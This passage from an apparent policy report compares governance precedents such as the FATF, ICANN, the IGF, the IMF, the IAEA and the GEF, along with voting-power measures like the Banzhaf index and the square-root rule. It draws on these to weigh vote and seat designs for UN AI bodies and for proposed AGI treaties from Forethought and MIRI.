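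The pandemic board had all three sources of authority and still changed little. Such authority gets a body heard, but somebody else usually has to act on what it says. In *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), Abbott, Snidal and colleagues describe how a body that lacks power over its target can enlist willing intermediaries that have some, which they call "orchestration". The body can offer these intermediaries information, support or public approval, but it can't command them. Orchestration works best when suitable intermediaries already exist, want roughly what the body wants, and see it as the natural leader in its field.

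Banks fit this description only partly. Many act on the grey list because they fear their regulators. This may help designers, since an intermediary doesn't have to share a body's aims if it has its own reason to take the findings seriously.

The successful bodies also gave people something specific to act on, such as a list of countries for a bank or a residue limit for a customs officer. A statement like "AI systems should be safe" is too vague for either of them to act on.

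### Who gains from this kind of influence

Influence through markets mostly helps states with large markets. None of the G7 countries, which founded the FATF, were on its grey list in June 2026. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024) argues that the listing process has implicit biases against developing countries. Rich states do face some scrutiny. Turkey, a NATO member, has been on the list, as Lawfare noted, and the FATF adopted an evaluation of the United States in October 2026. But the world's banks seem very unlikely to stop doing business with New York because of a bad report.

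Retaliation through the WTO has the same weakness. Antigua won a dispute with the United States over online gambling and in 2007 gained the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not open its market.

Equal votes can give poorer states more influence. In the 1995 vote on postponing the hormone decision, seven African states voted against delay, two voted for it and four abstained. Two of the seven could have reversed the result by changing sides. But other countries had chosen the question being voted on, and many Codex members were absent. The Commission noted at the same meeting that it had trouble reaching a quorum.

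Vanuatu did better because it chose the question and needed only votes and good lawyers. Its success depended on a court that treats small and large states as legal equals. The states it most wanted to influence can still ignore the answer, at least until their own judges apply it. An advisory body therefore seems most useful to outsiders when its findings help them use power they already have, such as votes in the Assembly, courts at home or a market they can regulate together. Kenya could not force an American developer to answer the UN AI Panel, but a Kenyan judge could rely on the Panel's findings in a case against that developer.

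### A checklist for the UN's AI bodies

The table applies the conditions from the older cases to the UN AI Panel and the AI Dialogue.

| Condition | Where it made a difference | Position of the Panel and Dialogue | What 2027 could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts whom rival sides trust | Ozone panels | Mostly met, but the United States opposed the Panel's appointment | Secure funding with strict rules on gifts |
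| Governments commit to the findings | IPCC | Missing | A resolution accepting the Panel's first full report as a whole |
| A decision soon after each report | Montreal Protocol | Partly met, by the September 2027 review | A regular date for deciding on the main findings |
| Another law refers to the advice | Codex | Missing | References in national laws or the Council of Europe's AI convention |
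| Others have a reason to act | FATF | Mostly missing | Commitments from regulators, insurers and public buyers to use the findings |
| Findings about particular states or companies | FATF | Missing, since the Panel has no right to information | A list of developers that answer its questions and those that refuse |
| A route to court | ICJ climate opinion | Available, but unused for AI | A request from the Assembly for an opinion |

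Secure funding supports an advisory body's other sources of influence. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* warns that the UN office which helps run both bodies relies heavily on voluntary funding, and that technology industry sponsors could use gifts to gain political influence. A bank or judge would have good reason to discount findings that a developer had helped pay for.

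The Assembly should probably not copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval. That process would give the United States and China a chance to weaken every sentence about their own developers, and it would be too slow for a report on fast-changing technology. Acceptance of a whole report, which the IPCC already uses for its long volumes, would give governments some ownership of the report without letting them edit it. The United States could still vote against it, so acceptance would bind its government less than approval would.

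A shared framework for evaluating frontier models, which the Geneva meeting failed to produce, could make the findings easier to use. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want regulators to develop it with the Panel and to include common risk categories and thresholds for what developers must disclose. A regulator in Brazil and a hospital buyer in Japan could then ask developers for the same test results. The framework would have no legal force at first, but the regulator could refuse to approve a model without those results, and the hospital could refuse to buy it.

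A common test has a better chance in 2027 than a list of uncooperative developers. The Panel's non-prescriptive mandate may not allow such a list, and companies would fight it. The test would also need the support of fewer governments, because a few large buyers and regulators could start using it before the rest of the UN agreed to it, much as European and American banks made the grey list matter without a vote. Poorer countries would then need to help write the test from the start.

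## What internet governance shows about giving outsiders a voice

People can ask for seats in the organisation that makes the decisions, instead of advising it from outside. Internet governance bodies have tried this for more than 25 years. Several are multistakeholder, meaning governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part. The most powerful is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California that began work in 1998. Companies have to follow its decisions. In 2000, it let internet users anywhere in the world elect five of its directors.

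### Why one list gives ICANN power

When someone visits example.org, their computer must find out which servers keep the records for names ending in .org. That information comes from the root zone, a list of all such endings and the servers responsible for each. ICANN coordinates what goes on the list. It also allocates blocks of the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other.

If an ending is missing from the root zone, practically nobody can reach the sites that use it. Anyone can publish a rival list, but very few people want one, because those who relied on it would sometimes reach different sites from everyone else. A company that wants to run a new ending therefore has to sign a contract with ICANN, which uses these contracts to impose its policies, such as a procedure for settling disputes over names.

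ICANN cannot make law. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), it has no regulatory authority from any government and may not regulate what people publish online. In its early years it also relied heavily on the United States. Stuart Lynn, then its president, admitted in ICANN's *President's Report* (2002) that all its achievements had depended on government support, particularly from the United States. The US government had made clear that it would not welcome changes to the root zone that bypassed ICANN.

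### The board and the people who choose it

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight. Organisations for numerical addresses, for country endings such as .ke, and for general endings such as .com pick two each, and a community of individual users picks one. ICANN's president has the last seat. Each of five world regions must have at least one director, and no region may have more than five, not counting the president. Government officials cannot be directors.

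The nominating committee fills half the board, so its membership matters. Of its 18 voting members, five come from the users' committee. Seven come from the organisation for general endings. Six of these represent companies that run or sell domain names, other businesses, internet providers, and owners of trademarks and other intellectual property, while the seventh represents consumer and civil society groups. Governments choose one member, and technical bodies and the organisations for addresses and country endings choose the other five. No single interest has a majority, but the domain name business has a say in choosing several members.

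Governments take part in ICANN mainly through the Governmental Advisory Committee, which sends a non-voting liaison to the board. The board must consider the committee's advice and give reasons if it doesn't follow it, according to Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws*. The committee's advice therefore rates as "must be answered" on the authority scale.

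Advice counts for more if no government formally objects to it. ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) lets the board reject this consensus advice only by a 60% vote, and the board must then try in good faith to find a solution that both sides can accept.

If all 16 directors vote, the 60% rule requires ten votes to reject the advice, only one more than a simple majority. A 2014 proposal would have raised the threshold to two-thirds, or 11 votes. CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (2014) opposed the change, but it came from a non-profit trust whose own bid to run .africa had drawn objections from governments.

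The duty to negotiate probably matters more than the extra vote, because it can delay a decision for years. Governments still don't have a veto. The board approved .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, in 2011 despite their advice, according to BTW Media. Any one government can also deny the others the stronger protection by objecting, which makes the rule most useful to states that can persuade the United States not to object.

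### The world election of 2000

ICANN's founders expected ordinary users to have a place on the board, but nobody agreed on how to choose their representatives. In 2000 ICANN tried an online election for five directors, one from each region. Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register as a member. ICANN sent each applicant a PIN by post, which they had to enter online before voting.

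It had planned for 5,000 to 10,000 members, but more than 158,000 people applied. The servers could not cope, and many others failed to register. Fewer than half of the applicants completed the process. ICANN (2000) published the results by region:

| Region | Members | Votes cast | Turnout | Director elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40.50% | Nii Quaynor |
| Asia, Australia and the Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.21% | Masanobu Katoh |
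| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.08% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.26% | Ivan Moura Campos |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.25% | Karl Auerbach |
| Total | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.49% | |

The turnout looks respectable only because it is measured among members. The world had about 500 million internet users in 2002, according to Mondaq, and fewer than one in 10,000 of them had voted. The regional seats kept other regions from outvoting Africa, but they also gave an African voter about 136 times the weight of an Asian voter.

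National campaigns largely decided the result in Asia. Many people in Japan feared losing the only Japanese seat on the board. Companies there emailed employees about how to register and whom to vote for, and a banner on Yahoo Japan brought in many more members. Chinese organisers responded by offering new members a chance to win a computer. Japanese business and government supported Katoh, who won 78% of the region's votes. The surge in members also raised the number of endorsements a candidate needed to get on the ballot, and a Taiwanese professor fell three short.

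In Africa, cost and unreliable post were bigger obstacles. Many people used email in internet cafés but could not afford to stay on the web long enough to register, and some of the PINs sent by post arrived late or not at all.

Even so, observers from the Carter Center (2000), an American non-profit that monitors elections, judged the vote reasonably free, open and competitive, and found no sign of deliberate manipulation. Voters in Europe and North America chose candidates nominated by other members over all those put forward by ICANN's nominating committee. Auerbach, the North American winner, later sued ICANN for access to its records and won, so the election put at least one determined critic in a position to see them.

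### Why ICANN did not hold another

The At Large Study Committee, led by former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, spent most of 2001 studying what to do next. Its *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) concluded that no affordable online election open to anyone with an email address could be reasonably safe from fraud or capture. It proposed letting people who owned domain names elect six of 19 directors. These voters would pay a membership fee, and their domain registrations would make them easier to verify. This would have excluded most internet users, though the committee wanted to keep looking for ways to include them.

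Lynn thought a world electorate was unrealistic. He argued that governments had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand people who had chosen to sign up, and he wanted governments to select some of the directors. The board agreed with him about elections and declined to hold more global ones, citing "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters" in ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002). A reform committee then rejected his plan to give governments seats. In June 2002 the directors approved a new structure without elected users and said they would consider an advisory committee for users, according to InternetNews' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform*.

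The board was right about capture, as Japan and China had shown. But it ended the elections after a single attempt, when better verification or a cap on votes from any one country might have reduced the problem. The process was also poor. In *Diary*, Auerbach (2002) complained that the public never saw the March resolutions before the meeting and that directors received most of them only a few hours ahead.

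Bildt's committee had recognized that users would hold a minority of seats on a board that could change its own rules, so the other directors could abolish those seats. It recommended requiring a supermajority for any such change once the new system was in place, but ICANN never adopted the system. Users went from electing five directors to electing none, and their community now nominates one.

### The end of American oversight

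Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which approved changes to the zone. Many governments resented one country having this role. In 2014 the United States offered to give it up, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place.

The plan worried people who relied on ICANN, because the American contract had been the main outside check on its board. They asked for new powers before the contract ended. ICANN wanted its independence and needed their support for the plan, which gave them far more bargaining power than the users had in 2002.

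Since 1 October 2016, five groups have shared these powers as the "Empowered Community". They are the three organisations for addresses, country endings and general endings, the users' committee and the governments' committee. Together they can:

- appoint and remove directors, or recall the whole board except the president
- reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to the bylaws
- block changes to the most important bylaws, and the sale of ICANN's main assets
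- enforce their rights in court

These are decision rights, but no group can use them alone, and some need the support of four of the five groups. The governments' committee also loses its vote when the other groups challenge the board for following the committee's consensus advice. Otherwise governments could help write a policy and then protect it from challenge.

The community regularly has the chance to use its power over ICANN's budget. For example, the Number Resource Organization, which represents the regional address registries, circulated a notice inviting the community to consider whether to reject the 2027 budget. Because the 2016 rules give the community's groups a formal say over the most important bylaws, a future board could not remove the community's powers as easily as the 2002 board dropped elections.

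### The fight over .amazon

In 2012, when ICANN was accepting applications for new web address endings, the American company Amazon applied for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese versions. Brazil and Peru objected, with the support of Bolivia, Ecuador and Guyana, according to Marby (2019), a letter from ICANN's president at the time. They argued that a private company should not have exclusive control of a name that people might need for protecting the rainforest and its culture. ICANN's rules protected the names of countries and of some much smaller places, such as the Isle of Man, but not the name of a river basin that several countries share.

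The objection worked at first. In 2013 the United States agreed to stay neutral, which let the other governments issue consensus advice against the application, and the board stopped it in May 2014. Amazon took the case to independent review, in which outside arbitrators check whether ICANN has followed its own rules, and won in July 2017. The arbitrators told ICANN to reopen the applications and evaluate them objectively, according to Domain Incite, a trade news site. The board needed a good public policy reason of its own and could not simply rely on the governments' advice.

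The governments' committee then asked the board to help the two sides negotiate. The eight members of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization wanted something close to a veto over how Amazon, the company, used the ending. The company offered to protect a list of names, give the states a minority position in any body that set policy for the ending, and provide some other benefits. The Internet Governance Project, a group of American academics, called this offer extremely generous and objected to the states' claim of sovereignty over a name already in use as a trademark. In September 2018 the states said the proposal was inadequate.

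ICANN's board lifted its block the next month, as Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported, and required Amazon to publish safeguards. In March 2019, the board gave the two sides a final short period to agree. In May, it accepted the company's proposal, finding no public policy reason to refuse. Colombia asked the board to reconsider, without success. Amazon signed the contracts in December 2019, according to BTW Media.

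The states therefore lost, although they delayed Amazon for more than seven years and won some concessions. Amazon had a reasonable case, because it had followed the published rules and nobody had shown that .amazon would hurt anyone in the region. But the circumstances favoured the developing countries, since eight states were on the same side, the United States was neutral and they faced only one company. If governments could not win under those conditions, they should not expect consensus advice to stop a determined company.

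The board's duty to give reasons also shaped the outcome. It mainly helped Amazon, because the board had followed the governments without giving good reasons of its own, and Amazon could pay lawyers to argue this. Such a duty usually looks like a protection for weaker parties, since it stops a board from ignoring them. An AI body with a similar right of review would probably need to fund legal help for poorer states and citizens' groups, and tell objectors early what kind of evidence would count.

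### A forum that only discusses

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has much less power. Governments agreed to create it at a 2005 UN summit in Tunis, partly because they could not settle who should control the root zone. Anyone can take part in its yearly meetings, but it makes no decisions. It is the closest precedent for the AI Dialogue, where companies and civil society can also speak but have no power to decide.

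The 2025 meeting, in Norway, drew 3,435 people in person and more than 6,000 online, according to BTW Media. IGF (2025) published two breakdowns by region, one for all participants and an unlabeled one that probably covers those who attended in person.

| Region | All participants | Second breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, North America and others in the UN's western group | 50% | 63% |
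| Asia and the Pacific | 16% | 11% |
| Africa | 14% | 10% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9% | 6% |
| Eastern Europe | 5% | 4% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 6% | 6% |

The western group has little more than a tenth of the world's people, so it was heavily over-represented by either count. Holding the meeting in Norway must explain some of this. If the second breakdown covers only those who travelled, online access made the meeting noticeably less western.

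Participants were spread more evenly across sectors. Civil society made up 32% of all participants, governments 27%, companies 19% and the technical community 15%. Most of the rest came from intergovernmental organisations.

Attendance is a poor measure of influence, however. Organisers chose about 51 workshops from 400 proposals, and most online participants arrived after the agenda was set. They could not vote on the meeting's themes or published messages.

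The forum's supporters point to its gradual effects. The DNS Research Federation credits it with inspiring national and regional forums and training young people from poorer countries who went on to lead work on internet policy. These are real benefits, but it is hard to tell how much would have happened without the forum.

The UN General Assembly used to renew the forum's mandate every few years, but in December 2025 it made the forum permanent, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports. Governments adopted the outcome document by consensus, although several delegations had significant reservations, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*. The permanent mandate makes the forum more secure than the AI Dialogue, but the forum still has no power to make decisions.

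### Open to everyone, easier for some

The main criticism of multistakeholder bodies is that open participation mostly helps people with the resources to take part. A domain name company can pay a lawyer to follow ICANN full time, while a volunteer from a consumer group in Lagos has to find time, money and perhaps a visa. NDI (2022), an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, argues that North America, Europe and China dominate discussions of internet policy, and that women, disabled people and those who speak little English struggle to take part even in rich countries.

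ICANN's rules require directors and members of the nominating committee to be able to work in English. Committee members are unpaid, apart from reimbursement for some expenses. Mediation between the community and the board takes place in English, and in Los Angeles County unless they agree on another location.

Money can also buy influence more directly. In 2002 Lynn wrote that ICANN depended on a few domain name companies for its income and that these companies had major influence over its budget. He added that most other businesses had stayed away, which left advocates for special interests over-represented. Lynn was arguing for reform, so he had reason to stress the problem, but he was also familiar with ICANN's finances.

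Defenders of the multistakeholder model mostly accept that participation is unequal and argue for fixing it. Global Network Initiative's *Rebalancing Power* calls for meaningful participation from the global majority while keeping multistakeholder bodies at the centre of digital cooperation. At a 2023 IGF session, speaker Jordan Carter named funding as a key remedy, according to Digital Watch's *Legitimacy of multistakeholderism in IG spaces* (2023). The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* also credits the model with helping the internet thrive by bringing in many kinds of expertise.

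The best argument for ICANN is that if governments ran the root zone alone, civil society would probably have less influence than it has now, and some governments would be tempted to use the root zone for censorship. That is a good reason to prefer ICANN to a purely intergovernmental body, but a weaker reason to be satisfied with who takes part, which people have complained about since the election of 2000. Paying for participants' time, travel and interpreters would help, but the money should not come from the companies they are supposed to check.

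### What would work for AI

The biggest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the root zone, the single list of domain endings that everybody uses. Amazon had to wait seven years because a domain ending is useless unless it is on that list. If an AI body refused to approve a new model, the developer could still offer it to customers through its own website. Rival models don't need a shared list to work. The body also could not recall a model whose weights were already public.

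The nearest thing in AI to a root zone is the supply of advanced chips, which a few companies control. If they sold only to developers that accepted a governing body's rules, that body could have considerable power. But those companies answer to their owners and to a few governments, and China makes some chips itself. Computers also have to keep consulting the root zone, whereas chips keep working after they are sold, so cutting off supplies would limit a developer's growth without stopping the models it already runs.

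Almost everyone who uses the internet gains from a single list of names, so even ICANN's critics usually want the system to keep working, but a frontier AI developer may gain by breaking rules that its rivals obey. ICANN also has a narrow technical job, and the Tony Blair Institute argues that problems like AI go well beyond what such bodies can handle. A body deciding how much risk the world should accept from advanced AI would probably face much deeper disagreements than one that assigns names.

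Some of ICANN's rules would still be useful to an AI body. It could let a coalition of users, governments and technical groups reject its budget or remove its directors. It could also protect outsiders' seats by giving the outsiders a veto over any change to those seats. It should not copy ICANN's open online election, which would be even harder to secure now that AI can run thousands of convincing fake accounts.

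Timing may matter as much as the rules. ICANN's community won its strongest powers when ICANN needed its support. An AI body might need similar support if it created a register of tested models and wanted regulators and hospitals in many countries to rely on it. Those countries could ask for seats and blocking powers before they agreed, but they would have less bargaining power once their hospitals depended on the register.

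## Sharing out votes among states

A country bargaining for a seat on an AI body needs to know how the body would share out votes and how many votes a proposal would need to pass. The same share of the votes can be worthless under one threshold and amount to a veto under another. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by a small research organisation, treats vote shares and thresholds as separate choices, along with which states belong and what the body may decide.

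### States, people, money or computing power

One vote per state is the easiest rule to agree on because nobody has to defend a formula. It also gives small countries a lot of weight. The least populous two-thirds of the UN's members have less than a tenth of the world's people, but they could pass an important resolution in the General Assembly against all the others. Large countries accept this mainly because they can ignore the resolutions.

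Giving states votes in proportion to population comes closer to counting people equally, although governments would still cast them. Seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have just over half the world's people, so together they could pass anything that needed a simple majority.

Allocating votes in proportion to technology would favour the states that have to carry out the decisions. But the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it would win every simple-majority vote on its own. The formula would also reward states for building more data centres, even though the body might want them to build fewer.

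A body can instead limit the number of seats and divide them by region, which keeps its council small enough to negotiate. This works best where neighbours want similar things, but Japan, for example, would not want China to speak for it about AI chips.

### The IMF and the American veto

The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, allocates votes mostly by each member's financial stake in it. Each of its 191 members also gets the same small number of basic votes. A formula based mainly on the size of a country's economy guides the stakes, but governments negotiate the final figures. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and Japan and China have about 6% each, although China's economy is several times the size of Japan's.

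Most decisions need a simple majority, and the executive board usually settles them by consensus. The most important ones, such as changing members' stakes, need 85% of the votes. The United States is the only country with more than 15%, so only it can block these decisions by itself. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have just over 14%, slightly too little to block them.

The United States can also use its veto to block any change to the voting shares that give it that veto. In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that moved some votes to China and other growing economies, but it took effect only in 2016, after Congress agreed. In 1978, members had raised the threshold for amending the IMF's founding articles from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto as the country's share declined.

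An AI body that weighted votes by money or computing power would face the same problem sooner, since shares of computing power can change a lot in two or three years. Its founders should probably agree on a formula that updates the votes automatically, because a state with more votes than the formula would give it is unlikely to vote for a correction.

### Technical leaders on the nuclear agency's board

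The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. Its board has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing board gives 13 of them to countries with advanced nuclear technology, including the most advanced country in any region that would otherwise have none of the 13. The agency's full membership elects countries to the other 22 for two-year terms, with a set number for each region.

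Every board member has one vote, and none has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China were among the three that voted against.

These rules guarantee that states with relevant expertise are present without letting them control the result. For AI, they would give seats to the United States, China, and the most advanced country in each of Africa and Latin America. But politics can influence which country counts as "most advanced". In 1977 the board gave Africa's technical seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which was then under apartheid and had the more developed nuclear industry. An AI board would argue similarly over whether making chips, training models or hosting data centres counts most.

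Regional seats are also hard to adjust. IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the board to 43, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect.

### Two majorities at once

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, so it needed both donors and developing countries to take part. When governments reformed it in 1994, donors wanted votes in proportion to their contributions, while developing countries wanted equal votes. The two groups settled on a double majority. If the GEF's council cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs support from members who represent 60% of the participating countries and 60% of the contributions.

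Donors therefore need the support of many recipients to direct the fund, and recipients can't spend the money unless donors agree. Either side can also halt the fund. In practice the council works by consensus, but its members negotiate knowing who could win or block a vote.

Most European Union laws need a double majority, meaning the support of at least 55% of member governments that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four governments must oppose a law to block it on population grounds, so three large countries cannot do so by themselves.

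The Montreal Protocol may be the most useful model for AI because its votes bind even the countries that lose them. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, provided it includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing countries voting. Governments have so far decided by consensus, but the United States did accept a treaty under which other countries could outvote it on what its companies may produce.

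### Why votes are not power

The European Economic Community, which later became part of the EU, gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each in 1958, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had nearly 6% of the votes but no power under this rule, because it could change the result only if the other states cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible since each of them had an even number of votes.

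The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. It is based on all the combinations of members that could pass a proposal. A member is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without that member's votes. Each member's share of the power is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

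Suppose a body has five members, A to E, with 35, 25, 15, 15 and 10 votes, and passing a proposal takes 51 votes, a threshold voting theorists call the quota. A and B can pass a proposal together, and each is critical because neither has enough votes without the other. If C joins them, C is not critical, because A and B already have 60 votes. But if A, C and D vote together, they have 65 votes and all three are critical. Over all the winning combinations, A is critical 10 times, B 6 times, C and D 4 times each, and E twice. A therefore accounts for 10 of the 26 times a member is critical, which gives it about 38% of the power.

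| Member | Votes | Power at 51 | Power at 66 | Power at 51 votes plus any three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 38% | 40% | 33% |
| B | 25 | 23% | 30% | 19% |
| C | 15 | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| D | 15 | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| E | 10 | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Winning combinations, out of 32 | | 14 | 8 | 13 |

Raising the threshold to 66 gives A a veto, because the other members have only 65 votes in total. C and D each lose a third of their power and end up with the same power as E, despite having 50% more votes than E. If a proposal instead needs 51 votes and the support of any three members, B loses its advantage over C and D. E gains power because its support now counts toward the three members required.

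The last row counts how many of the 32 possible groups of supporters could pass a proposal. A unanimity rule would give every member 20% of the power, but that equality can mean very little when only one of the 32 groups, the one with every member in it, could pass anything.

The index treats every combination as equally likely, but in real politics some are more likely than others. If C and D always vote together, they behave like a single member with 30 votes. The index also doesn't account for who writes the proposals. It is most useful for catching mistakes like Luxembourg's vote allocation before a treaty makes them permanent.

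### The square-root rule

The British scientist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population if citizens of large and small countries are to be treated equally.

If every country held a referendum to instruct its delegate, one voter would decide the result only if all the others split evenly. If the *n* other voters choose independently and are equally likely to pick either side, the chance of an even split is about √(2/(π*n*)). A voter in a country with four times as many people therefore has half the chance of deciding the referendum. If that country's delegate has twice as much power, voters in both countries have equal influence over the delegates' decision.

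India has about 49 times as many people as Nepal, so the rule would give it seven times as much power. The United States would have about half as much power as India, although it has less than a quarter of the people.

The square-root rule applies to voting power, so a designer who uses it still has to choose votes and a threshold that give states the right Banzhaf shares. Poland campaigned for square-root voting in the EU in 2007, under the slogan "the square root or death", but the EU adopted the double majority instead.

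Real voters follow parties and watch the same news, so their votes aren't independent like coin tosses, and large countries often have lopsided majorities. That strengthens the case for allocating votes more nearly in proportion to population. The rule also assumes that citizens instruct their governments, which isn't true of China. In practice, it may be most useful as a compromise between equal votes for every state and votes by population, since neither India nor Nepal is likely to accept the other's preferred system.

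### Proposals that set out votes on AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought presents the plan as tentative work in progress.

Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would instead stop everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rewrote it as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a very different council.

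The Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi began the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which calls for an assembly to write a treaty. In 2024 its organisers began promoting the idea mainly through a new group, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, according to the Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*.

| Proposal | Who votes, and with what weight | What a decision needs | Who can block |
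|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Governments, by equity: 52% for the United States, 15% for eight other founders together | A majority of votes; for major decisions, two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | The United States; on major decisions, also any four other founders |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | All parties equally in a conference; 15 states equally on a council | A majority for most council decisions | No single state, except on treaty amendments |
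| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China at first, equally | Agreement of both | Either |
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative | Delegates to an assembly, mainly by population and GDP | A majority or larger majority, then ratification | No single state |

### Intelsat and the plan to copy it

Forethought modelled its project on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began in 1964 with votes in proportion to investment. The American company Comsat had 61%, Western European countries had about 30%, and Australia, Canada and Japan shared most of the rest.

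Comsat could have outvoted all the other members combined, so the founders required the votes in favour of an important decision to exceed the largest member's votes by 12.5 percentage points. Comsat therefore needed some support from abroad for these decisions, though the other members still could not make them without Comsat.

The founders had also agreed to replace these rules later. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A decision could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors, however many votes they held. Within nine years, the United States had given up both its majority and its veto, and it needed three allies to block a decision that everyone else wanted.

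Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* does not claim that the Intelsat model is clearly better than others, such as CERN. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival network, which is one reason for caution.

The founding members in Forethought's proposal would be the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the others have important parts of the chip industry. Forethought leaves out Taiwan in the hope that China might join later.

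With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide every ordinary matter alone. Its Banzhaf share would be 100%, and Japan's would be zero, as Luxembourg's was in 1958. Forethought defends this by arguing that most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving other countries influence over a few decisions, and that limiting their influence to those decisions makes the United States more likely to agree and keeps the project quick.

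The few decisions are important ones, including what goals the AI should have, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree to them, so Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan could together stop a release. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States would then need less than 15 percentage points more of the vote, which it could get from later investors even if every other founder objected.

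The draft also leaves open whether non-voting equity, which companies and individuals could buy, counts towards the total. If they bought all of the 23% on sale, countries would hold the other 77%, and the United States would hold just over two-thirds of that. If non-voting equity did not count, the United States could then make even major decisions alone.

Forethought also wants hardware to back up the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could shut any of them down. Each founder would keep part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking the weights would require two-thirds of the founders. If this worked, a government that ignored a vote would have trouble using the model, which is much better protection than a treaty usually gives the losing side.

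Almost every other country would get money but no seat on the board. States that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10% of the equity, with half divided equally and half by population. Nigeria would get about 0.17%, while a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks such a group may be the only feasible way to bring AGI under some international control.

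### From fifteen seats to two

MIRI's earlier draft resembles the nuclear agency's rules. A conference of all members, with one vote each, would set overall policy and adopt the budget. The 15-seat council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected by region. It would approve surprise inspections by simple majority, so eight members could send inspectors to an American data centre over the objections of all five permanent members.

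The council would need a two-thirds majority to grant exceptions to the limits on training, for medical technology for instance, or to appoint or dismiss the agency's head. It would also need ten members present to do its work, so the five permanent members could stop it by staying away only if they persuaded one other state to join them.

The later draft replaces all this with a council of the United States and China. Both must agree to any new policy, and either can veto the technical staff's decisions. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The two states can invite others to join their debates or, eventually, the council.

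The agreement would affect people outside the two countries. It would prohibit training that uses more than 10^24 calculations, a limit slightly below what developers used for some leading models in 2025. Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A university in São Paulo could need permission from both governments to train a medium-sized model, even though Brazil would have no vote on the limits.

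Scher and colleagues argue that the council should reflect the real distribution of power and that a small council can change the rules faster. They leave its eventual membership to negotiation. Their case for speed is reasonable, since better software can make a limit on computing power outdated. But two rivals who must agree on everything may be slower than 15 states that can vote, and an outdated limit would stay in place while they disagreed.

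A ban also depends on countries that have no vote. Its inspectors would need help finding chips in countries from Malaysia to the Gulf, and governments may do less to help enforce rules they had no part in writing. MIRI was still promoting the agreement in May (*Summary*, 2026).

### A constitutional convention for AI

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative takes its method from the United States in 1787, when delegates from most of the 13 states wrote a constitution by majority vote. It proposes an assembly to draft the charter of a new organisation, which would set safety standards, ban dangerous AI and run a shared laboratory. Citizens would directly elect 20% of the delegates, and another 5% would be chosen by lottery.

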